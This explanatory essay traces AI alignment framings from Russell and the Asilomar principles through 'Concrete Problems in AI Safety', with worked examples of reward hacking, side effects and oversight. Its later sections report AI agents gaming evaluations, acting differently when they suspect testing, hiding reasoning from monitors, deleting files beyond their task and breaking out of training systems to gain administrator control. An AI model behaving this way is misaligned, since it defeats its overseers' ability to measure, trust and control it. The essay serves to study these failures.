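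Adding up utilities is a moral theory that many people reject. To see why, suppose a trinket is worth 60 dollars to a shopper and its price of 30 dollars to the shop. If she buys it, she gains 30 and the shop gains nothing. If she steals it and nobody catches her, she gains 60 and the shop loses 30. The total is 30 either way. A utilitarian can make theft come out worse by counting the shopkeeper's anger and the harm to trade, but most people don't need this sum to think that theft wrongs the shopkeeper.

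Russell himself did not rely only on adding up preferences. In the same exchange he said that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief in killing them "every time". Suppose 1,000 believers would each gain 1 from a killing and the victim would lose 900. The total favours the believers by 100, and if the victim's loss were larger, a larger congregation would outweigh it. A right that wins every time therefore limits the adding of preferences, and Russell took this limit from ordinary morality.

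Other ways of combining preferences have problems too. Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed to theorems by ethicists that appear to show that no formal definition of what is good for a population can respect all our strong moral intuitions. A machine that maximizes total utility will choose 2,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, with a utility of 1 each, over 100 flourishing people with a utility of 10 each. A machine that maximizes average utility will count creating people with miserable lives as an improvement, as long as everyone else is more miserable.

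The same question now arises with language models, which companies train partly on people's judgements of their answers. Slides for a Stanford course phrase it as "Whose example?" and ask whether ChatGPT should depict the prophet Muhammad or give tips on evading the police. They warn that majority behaviour may drown out minority values.

### Two principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published a list of 23 principles from it. The list has separate entries for "Value Alignment" and "Human Values". According to the first, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". This is close to Russell's formula of 2014, and like Russell, the participants did not say which humans or which values they meant.

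Under the second entry, people should design and operate AI systems in general to be "compatible with ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". Here "values" has its everyday moral sense, and the entry rules out some preferences. If most people in a country wanted a machine to silence a minority, a machine that did so might be aligned with their preferences, but it would violate the minority's rights. In slides for a conference that month, Russell (2017) still named behaviour as the best source of information about human values. A robot that relied on behaviour would respect dignity only as far as people's behaviour showed respect for it.

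The entry on human values does not explain how to resolve conflicts between its ideals, such as when a cultural tradition restricts women's freedom. In a separate principle on research funding, the participants listed "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the questions that still needed work.

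## What did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" study instead of values?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published seven months before the Asilomar conference, set out an agenda that did not depend on an answer to that question. It studied accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from the poor design of real AI systems. In an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps never stated precisely, and the system does something harmful that the designer didn't expect. Six machine-learning researchers wrote the paper: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, John Schulman of OpenAI and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's share of the work.

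This definition excludes intentional harm. Amodei and colleagues named abuse (a person uses an AI system to attack others) and security (an attacker targets the AI system itself) as related subjects they did not cover. They also set aside privacy, fairness, the transparency of complicated models, and policy on the economic and social effects of AI, though they thought research on all of these subjects was urgent. "Concrete Problems" is much narrower than the 2015 research priorities, which had covered some of them.

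*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* surveys existing research, 170 papers by the count in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). It sorts the difficulties into five problems and proposes remedies and experiments for others to try, but contains no new experiments or theorems. It describes its ideas about wrong objectives as preliminary, and many of the remedies take up a single paragraph.

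Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. This error, which is close to what the 2015 priorities called a failure of validity, produces negative side effects and reward hacking. Or the designer may be able to recognise good results, for instance by asking a person, but find it too expensive to do so often. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. The objective may also be right, but the system may still do harm because it has seen too little data, or the wrong data. This category includes safe exploration and distributional shift. The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

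"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that these problems would grow as reinforcement learning spread, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as systems began to act without waiting for a person. A speech recogniser that only prints text can do limited damage, but a program that runs an industrial process can do harm that nobody can correct in time. Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper.

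### Negative side effects

A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its way. If the reward mentions only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over whenever that saves a little time. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but would also need penalties for damaging electrical sockets, walls and other people's belongings. This is Russell's point about the variables an objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues added that engineers might find one solution for many tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting, cleaning or carrying. They also argued that side effects are more likely to do harm than good, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them.

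The most direct remedy is to penalise change. If *s*₀ is the state of the room at the start and *s*ᵢ its state now, the robot's reward becomes

$$R'(s_i) = R(s_i) - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0)$$

where *d* measures how different the two states are and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 3 steps and breaks the vase, and the long route takes 5. Let *d* simply count the objects that have changed.

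| Plan | Objects changed | No penalty | Penalty of 4 each | Penalty of 6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | Box and vase | 7 | −1 | −5 |
| Long route | Box | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Stand still | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 4, the long route is best. With a penalty of 6, the robot does best to leave the box where it is, because the penalty applies to the move the designer wanted as well as to the broken vase. Any penalty between 2 and 5 works in this room, but a designer can calculate that range only by knowing how much the harmful shortcuts save.

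The penalty has a worse fault, which Amodei and colleagues pointed out. It compares the room with its original state, regardless of who changed it. If a colleague puts a mug on a desk while the robot is working, the robot loses 4 points, and it can win them back by taking one step to throw the mug away. A robot with this objective would resist any change to the room, whether people or natural processes caused it.

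A better baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. The colleague's mug would still be on the desk, so the robot isn't penalized for it, and throwing it out counts as a change. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the robot with a policy known to be safe but inefficient, and improving from there. Any version also depends on how the designer describes the room, because a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature or as a source of endless change.

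"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests learning a penalty for side effects from many tasks, or giving the robot a prior belief that random changes are usually bad. Another suggestion is to penalise influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. One measure of influence from information theory is empowerment, roughly the number of bits of information that an agent's choice of actions can transmit to its own future state. This measure gives odd results. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. If someone writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at the maximum, even if the robot has little effect on anything else. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to break a vase now so that it no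 longer has the ability to break it later.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a first experiment in a simulated room, where an agent would have a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many vases would be in different places each time. The experiment would test whether the agent could learn to avoid the vases without being told to. Others soon built similar tests. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), one task in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy environments, requires an agent to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts those environments for agents based on language models.

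Current agents cause side effects in computer systems more often than in rooms. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A person would have known to check whether the file was in use, but the instruction to free space gave the agent no reason to, just as the instruction to move a box gave the robot no reason to go around the vase.

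### Reward hacking

The robot that breaks a vase still delivers the box, but in reward hacking the system scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes, like the vacuum robot that tips out its dirt.

It is tempting to blame each case on a careless designer. Amodei and colleagues argued instead that the cases have general causes, which they tried to list:

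- The robot can observe its goal only imperfectly, so the designer has to reward what it sees.
- Complicated systems contain bugs, and a capable agent has more ways to find them.
- If the reward comes from a learned model, the agent may find inputs that the model wrongly scores very highly.
- A measure may match the goal until the agent optimises it (Goodhart's law). Cleaning usually uses up bleach, but a robot that earns reward for using bleach can pour it down the drain.
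- Some objectives reinforce themselves. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, an advert with a lucky first day gets more clicks, then larger type, then more clicks again.
- A sensor or a circuit has to compute the reward somewhere, and an agent that can act widely enough can tamper with it. Researchers call this wireheading. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has a reason to coerce that person.

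"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offered ten remedies for reward hacking and did not claim that any of them covered the whole problem. The simplest is to cap the reward. If the vacuum robot can't earn more than the 10 points it gets for cleaning the floor once, it gains nothing by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. But an office robot rewarded for seeing no mess could still reach its cap immediately by closing its eyes. Designers could also score the robot by two measures and count only the lower score. Closing its eyes might then earn 10 from the camera and 2 from the owner, so the robot would get 2. This method would fail if the robot hid the mess from both under a rug.

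Model lookahead is aimed at tampering. Suppose a robot earns 10 points a day for cleaning, and could instead rewrite its reward function so that everything is worth 1,000. Over ten days, cleaning brings in 100 points and rewriting brings in about 10,000. The trouble is that the robot's reward on each day comes from whatever function is installed on that day:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_t R_t(s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{lookahead: } \sum_t R_0(\hat s_t)$$

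With lookahead, the robot predicts the future states *ŝ*ₜ that a plan leads to and scores them all by its current reward function, *R*₀. It predicts that rewriting the function would leave the office dirty, which *R*₀ scores as 0, so it cleans instead. Amodei and colleagues compared this with a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but does not want to become an addict.

The method works only if *R*₀ scores the state of the office. If *R*₀ scores the camera image, the robot will still close its eyes. A robot that judges every future by its current reward function also has a reason, the one Omohundro described, to stop its programmers from correcting that function. The method therefore guards against one kind of tampering but makes the robot harder to correct, which the paper doesn't discuss.

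Other remedies would make the reward harder to game. A second agent could search for situations that the first one rates highly and a person would rate badly. Training could keep the agent from learning how its reward is generated, or engineers could isolate the reward signal and formally verify parts of the system. They could also set trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an agent pursuing the intended goal would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploits one. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" a trip wire and still do less obvious harm.

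"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment with a "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent alter its own perceptions to show a high reward. It called for environments where such a box arises naturally, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can bend the light around itself. The aim was to find learning methods that would keep the agent pursuing the goal outside the box.

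Ten years later, reward hacking is the most visible of the five problems, and it interferes with attempts to measure what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would take. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

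| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tests are reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Excluding the attempts removes several of the long tasks, which are the informative ones for a strong model.

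METR was not alone in finding this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in tests of hacking ability. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, which AISI took as a sign that the details of training matter a lot.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents cheat. Each assignment implies that the agent should do its own work, but a clue in its files leads to an answer it should not use. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is not cheating, but opening the file is. Across nine agents, overall cheating rates ranged from 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for xAI's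 Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, or a reminder to submit one's own work, often reduced cheating a good deal but did not end it. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command.

Measured rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5's rate is 11 per cent on CheatBench and 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's December 2026 figures, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer peralice (2026) put it at about 30 per cent on a third set of tests. Peralice also reported tentative evidence of the trip-wire problem. In one environment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by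 saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Phan and colleagues, testing earlier models, had found that agents cheated no less in runs where they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested. If newer models do tell tests from ordinary work, a low score on a test with a planted temptation is weaker evidence of honesty than it was.

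Nobody has a robust fix for reward hacking, according to Rogero's 2026 survey for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Tests that are harder to exploit reduce the behaviour, but stronger models then find other ways to exploit them. Rogero also describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to hack rewards became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable helped, presumably because they then learned less about breaking rules, but the reasons are poorly understood.

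### Scalable oversight

The cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones. The real objective is something like how happy the owner would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no owner will do that after every training run. The designer has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the owner looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals leave out some of what the owner cares about, which makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

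Amodei and colleagues proposed studying scalable oversight as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on all of them. It could ignore the episodes without a reward, but then it would learn very slowly. The task is to learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward.

One method is to train a second model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the true reward is missing. For example, a robot might clean 1,000 offices while the owner inspects 100 of them, chosen at random, and scores each out of 10. Offices with no visible dirt average 8 and the others average 3. The predictor can use these averages to fill in the 900 missing scores, and the robot learns from all 1,000. If the robot then tries sweeping rubbish under the rug, the predictor gives those offices an 8, because they have no visible dirt,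 until the owner inspects one and gives it a 1.

If the robot uses the trick in *n* offices, the chance that the owner inspects none of them is 0.9ⁿ. For 20 offices that is 12 per cent, and for 44 it is 1 per cent. Random inspection therefore catches a common trick quickly but may miss a rare one. In what the paper calls the active version, the robot chooses which episodes to have scored. A robot that asks about whatever is least familiar would ask about the first time it hid a mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues thought an agent with an accurate but rare measure of approval would have a reason to communicate openly, since it benefits from easily obtained signals only while they match the real verdict, and hiding the mess would break that match.

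"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested giving the system statistics about its decisions as a group instead of evaluating each one. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, another approach it proposed, a top-level agent assigns subtasks to other agents and rewards them for completing these, so a person needs to judge only the top-level agent's infrequent, large decisions. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that the lower agents may then fail to serve the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve the person's.

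"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes experiments that begin with a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. The agent sees its reward on only a random 10 per cent of episodes, and the researcher checks whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward. Atari games come next. The agent watches the score on the screen and receives only a few direct rewards, or asks for its reward on a particular frame, such as one where an enemy ship blew up. After that, a person could reward a real robot directly.

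Learned reward models have since become a standard part of training language models, and reward hacking has come with them. Phan and colleagues describe how people's preference for answers that agree with them can teach a model to flatter instead of telling the truth. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes models that learn to get high scores from the reward model or to please human raters. Another, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), explains one way this happens. A reward model that gives a single number doesn't show how unsure it is, so training can push the system towards cases where the number is wrongly high.

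Overseers of today's agents can check for cheating with little effort by asking a model whether it cheated or by reading the notes it writes while it works. AISI found the first method unreliable, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts and found that the model had written out a rationale in 72 per cent of the reward-hacking episodes, but in AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their notes. Developers could penalise suspicious notes during training, but Rogero reports that this can teach models to hide their reasoning and continue hacking.

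### Safe exploration

A learning agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. The office robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally choosing a random action. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 actions a day and chooses 1 per cent of them at random. If one random action in 1,000 is as bad as putting the wet mop in the socket, there will be an accident every ten days on average. Some algorithms assume that anything they haven't tried is good, which would lead the robot to try the socket.

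Engineers often keep a learning system from trying dangerous actions by writing rules against them into its program. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a rule that overrides its learned policy and gains height when it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few dangers and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every way a system running a power grid might fail. They thought some background knowledge should be enough to avoid many dangers. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

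"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly reviewed existing work on this problem, which was the best studied of the five. One family of methods changes what the agent maximises. Suppose a new way of mopping saves 10 minutes in 99 offices out of 100 but floods the server room in the other, losing 500 minutes. It saves 4.9 minutes per office on average, so an ordinary agent adopts it, while an agent that judges actions by their worst case does not. Applied strictly, the worst-case rule would stop the robot from doing almost anything, since nearly every action has a bad worst case. Some methods instead limit only the probability of a very large loss.

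Another method uses a trusted policy, which may be dull but can always get the system out of trouble. The agent may explore as long as the trusted policy could still recover. Imagine a drone diving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 10 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 10} = 20 \text{ metres}$$

At 60 metres above the ground, the drone can keep diving and learn from it. At 25 metres it can't, because another half-second would use up 10 metres and leave it only 15. The learner can explore freely inside the safe region, and the trusted policy takes over at the edge. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the drone and its surroundings, so a downdraught missing from the model can still cause a crash.

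Designers can also move exploration into a simulator or reduce the need for it by starting from an expert's demonstrations. Alternatively, the agent can ask a person before doing anything risky, but a robot that explores a hundred times a day will soon ask more often than its supervisor can handle. It therefore has to judge for itself which actions are risky enough to ask about, and find something harmless to do while it waits for an answer.

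Amodei and colleagues wanted a set of toy environments with many kinds of catastrophe that followed enough of a pattern for a clever agent to foresee them. If the dangers were arbitrary, agents would only memorise them.

In 2026, harm during training reached systems outside the simulator. Rogero reports that for over two months OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI said its models did this during pre-deployment testing, while trying to solve a hacking challenge.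 The wet mop is a poor comparison because these agents were pursuing a score. But the incident fits the paper's argument against listing dangers in advance, because OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and the agents took another.

### Distributional shift

A system often does worse when its inputs differ from its training data, and it may be just as confident as before. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap if it has never seen a pet. Some of the paper's authors had seen this problem in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which made many mistakes on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often does well on new inputs and can detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

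One classical approach estimates how badly a system will do by reweighting the training data. Let *p*₀(*x*) be how often an input *x* occurs in training and *p*\*(*x*) how often it occurs in use. The engineer gives each training example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Suppose 90 per cent of a speech system's training recordings are clean and 10 per cent are noisy. The system gets 2 per cent of words wrong on the clean recordings and 30 per cent wrong on the noisy ones, so its overall error is 4.8 per cent. In use, 10 per cent of recordings are clean and 90 per cent are noisy. The error in use can be estimated without labelling any new recordings, by giving the clean training recordings a weight of 1/9 and the noisy ones a weight of 9. The estimated error is then 0.2 + 27 = 27.2 per cent.

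The method becomes unreliable when the two situations are far apart. If only one training recording in 1,000 is noisy, its weight is 900, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that recording. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. A dark puddle in a factory may always be oil, which needs solvent, while an identical puddle in an office is coffee on a carpet. Reweighting the factory puddles cannot reveal this difference, and without labels from the office the robot cannot test the assumption. Amodei and colleagues considered this especially bad for safety because the system fails silently.

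They were more hopeful about methods that assume less. Unsupervised risk estimation tries to work out only how often a system is wrong, using inputs without labels. For a simple version, take two systems that answer the same yes-or-no questions, are right equally often, and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If the two robots agree on 82 per cent of new questions, each is right about 90 per cent of the time, assuming they do better than chance. If agreement falls to 58 per cent, accuracy has fallen to about 70 per cent, and the engineers can tell without marking any answers. But two robots with the same factory training would both wrongly use the solvent, and their agreement would make them seem more accurate than they are.

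Training on many different kinds of data also helps, as one of the paper's authors had found for speech. Engineers still need to know what a system should do once it detects an unfamiliar case. If there is time, it can naturally ask a person. An agent that can act has other options, such as moving closer to someone it can't hear. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset and then testing it on noisy and accented speech, looking at its confidence more than its accuracy. About 90 per cent of the words it is 90 per cent sure of should be right, even when the recording is bad.

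Rogero cites a 2018 case in which models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans. He classes this as reward hacking, which fits the 2016 scheme because the models found an easy way to score well. It could also count as distributional shift in that scheme, because the shortcut stopped working when the data changed.

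The shift from testing to real use is a difficulty for the newest models. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raised the concern that systems might not notice when their situation has changed. Fable 5.2's behaviour suggests that a model may notice the change and act differently because of it. In its September 2026 safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor did, and listed the model's awareness of being evaluated as one limit on how far those results generalise.

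## Why did "Concrete Problems" avoid talk of values, and how far did the two framings differ?

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident by the gap between what a designer had in mind and what the system did. That is close to the gap Russell called the value alignment problem, but the word "alignment" does not occur in their paper. "Value" occurs mainly as a technical term from reinforcement learning, as in "value function", which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state. Elsewhere it means usefulness or appears in the title of a cited work, such as Dewey's *Learning What to Value*. The closest to an exception is the passage on trip wires, which an agent should leave alone "if its value function is correct". The term there seems to mean whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

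"Concrete Problems" discusses values in other terms, such as "human preferences" and "the designer's intent", and borrows from the Berkeley group. It points out that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be avoided. The underlying goal is a machine that understands the people around it and does not harm their interests. The paper suggests the cooperative game between a human and a robot as one way to build such a machine, but describes practical systems of this kind as still a long way off. It also suggests inverse reinforcement learning, both to reduce exploration and to learn a reward function that engineers would freeze before the robot began to act. The robot then couldn't influence the function, but engineers couldn't improve it afterwards either.

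One proposal in "Concrete Problems" reverses the roles in the Berkeley game, where the human acts so that the robot can work out her goal. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a robot to act so that an onlooker can work out its goal. Someone who watches a robot carry a box around a vase can tell that it is delivering the box, but if it smashes the vase on the way, she may wonder whether smashing it was the goal. A robot that has learned to be easy to read therefore has some reason to avoid side effects. The paper thanks Hadfield-Menell, Dewey and Taylor for discussions, so Amodei and colleagues knew the people working on values, and they used some of the same methods without the vocabulary of values.

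### The reasons the authors gave

Neither "Concrete Problems" nor the post announcing it explained why the paper avoided talk of values, but the paper did explain its focus on accidents. Public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed productively without these scenarios, and that relying on them could lead to speculative discussions "that lack precision". They cited two critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, both of whom had written responses to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Olah's announcement similarly called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked researchers to ground their concerns in real machine learning.

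Amodei gave a more personal account in August 2016 to Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in a conversation recorded for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). He described speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speakers and terribly on everyone else. He had also seen Google's photo software label Black people as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, in which mistakes could have physical results and which Google was using to control the power in its data centres.

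When he looked for research on such failures, he found papers scattered across largely unrelated fields, many written before the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he thought that a researcher who wanted to know how machine learning goes wrong should, for the time being, stick to the kinds of system people had built. He wanted to work between these two bodies of writing.

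Amodei's main argument was for what he called "the empirical feedback loop". A researcher guesses that a system has a certain fault, tests for it, finds that only part of the guess was right, changes the system and tests again. Someone who thinks a penalty will stop a simulated robot from breaking vases can run it a thousand times with the penalty and a thousand times without, and compare how many vases break. In 2016 nobody could run such tests on a machine that understood human values in general. This is a good argument for starting with vases, but it gives less reason to think that the lessons will hold for far more capable machines, and Amodei only hoped that they would.

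He did not dismiss the long-term worry. He told Baum that one would arrive at some of Bostrom's scenarios through an AI system that was more powerful than people and had the faults described in "Concrete Problems". He called his difference with the people who worked on those scenarios "more tactical". The paper's conclusion adds that small accidents also matter for a practical reason, because they could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems.

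### What two of the authors had written about values in 2015

Two of the paper's authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had written informally about AI safety the year before, and "Concrete Problems" credits both as inspiration. Both had openly discussed learning values.

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt asked whether AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and whether it also needs extra precautions. He was confident about the ordinary engineering because machine learning produced fragile systems. One program identified names in text with 92 per cent accuracy but managed only 58 per cent on a collection that looked much the same. He was less sure about extra precautions but thought they were probably necessary, partly because of values. A machine that learns a false fact can notice that its predictions fail, he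 wrote, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. The midnight coffee example raised the same difficulty for Russell's hope that values would be no harder to learn than facts.

Steinhardt's list of five research directions begins with value learning, followed by learning from indirect evidence. He thought value learning would need the second because people are often wrong about what they value, often act immorally, and change their minds over time. He answered the objection that this research was premature by saying that researchers already understood some of the risks, that some would arise in the medium term, and that the research would often make existing systems more usable. "Concrete Problems" gives much the same reply, but of the five directions, it gives the least space to value learning, at least under that name.

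Christiano's distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning helps to explain where the talk of values went. He drew it in an essay preserved on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Ambitious value learning tries to learn a person's preferences about the very long term. A machine that had learned them could go on pursuing her goals after her death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Narrow value learning tries to learn the goals behind what she is doing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, so that the machine can help her achieve them. The machine may correct a mistake that she would recognise as one, but it doesn't pursue wildly different plans on her behalf.

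Christiano saw the appeal of the ambitious version but doubted that anyone could carry it out. It requires answers to questions that people answer inconsistently, such as how much weight to give other people's welfare, and he thought that in many of these cases there may be no single fact about what a person wants. He did not see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. He had the impression that most practical researchers did not regard the ambitious version as a goal.

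The objection to the narrow version is that a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make far better long-term plans than people can. People will want to use those plans, and somebody will then have to judge outcomes unlike any the machine has met. Christiano replied that a machine could do a lot by pursuing people's short-term goals. For instance, people want to stay in control of the AI systems they use, and a machine could use all its ingenuity to keep them in control without settling any question about the distant future. It could also help people deliberate by catching errors that they would agree were errors, and leave the large questions to them. This assumes that a machine can learn a robust concept of "control", and Soares's smiling figures show how badly a learned concept can go wrong. Christiano granted that nobody yet understood well how narrow value learning bears on the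 control of superintelligent systems.

By this distinction, "Concrete Problems" contains a fair amount of value learning, all of it narrow. The robot that has to tell sweet wrappers from mobile phones is learning what its owner cares about. Amodei gave Conn's listeners a subtler case, a concert ticket lying on the floor. The ticket is rubbish if the concert was yesterday, but the owner will be upset to lose it if the concert is tomorrow.

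### The reasons other people supplied

"Concrete Problems" may have used the word "accidents" to win over AI researchers, many of whom disliked talk of superintelligence in 2016. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn, who watched that summer's White House symposia on AI, noticed that researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues but kept raising control and transparency when they described their own work. MIT Technology Review read the paper as an attempt by Google, which had invested heavily in AI, to "carve out a middle way" between alarm about AI and the irritation that alarm caused.

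The reception fits this reading. Amodei said that machine-learning researchers were extremely positive, including Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, who said the right people were asking the right questions. Amodei thought people like Etzioni had disliked vagueness, because nobody could tell them how to work on the problem. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld had called on researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's law that robots must not harm humans, and "Concrete Problems" cites their paper as an early call for work on safety. People worried about the long term were pleased too. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called "Concrete Problems" a milestone, relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

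But the warm reception does not show why the authors chose this framing, and Amodei said the response was more positive than he had anticipated. A wish for acceptance probably played some part, since the paper opens by assuring readers that AI is likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial. Still, the authors' stated reasons would have led to much the same paper without that wish. Before any of them had a profession to persuade, Christiano had already doubted that anyone could learn values in full.

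### One robot, described four ways

Both *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* and "Concrete Problems" include some version of a vacuum robot that tips out its dirt and collects it again. One could also describe the robot in the terms used in the Berkeley paper on the cooperative game, or in those used in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

| Agenda | The fault | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
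| Research priorities (2015) | The robot meets its specification, but the specification, or an assumption behind it, is wrong | Specify better; for very general machines, learn values; keep the ability to correct the machine |
| Berkeley game (2016) | The robot treats the written reward as the whole of what its owner wants | Give the robot the owner's reward as its goal, without telling it what that is, and let it learn |
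| MIRI's agenda (2014) | The goal does not capture what the operators intended, and a capable robot would defend it | Learn the operators' preferences; make the robot accept correction |
| "Concrete Problems" (2016) | Reward hacking: the reward measures something that usually goes with a clean floor | Cap the reward, use several measures, or have the owner inspect a sample; test the result |

All four would agree about what the robot did, and that a more capable robot would do it more thoroughly, but their remedies fail in different ways. Suppose an engineer caps the reward at 10 points, with one point per gram of dirt collected. On Monday the floor holds 10 grams, and the robot cleans it and stops. On Tuesday it holds 15 grams, and the robot stops with 5 still on the carpet. If the engineer raises the cap to 15, the robot will clean all of Tuesday's dirt, but on a day with 10 grams it will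 tip out 5 and collect them again. The cap works only when it happens to match the amount of dirt that day, which the owner could see at a glance.

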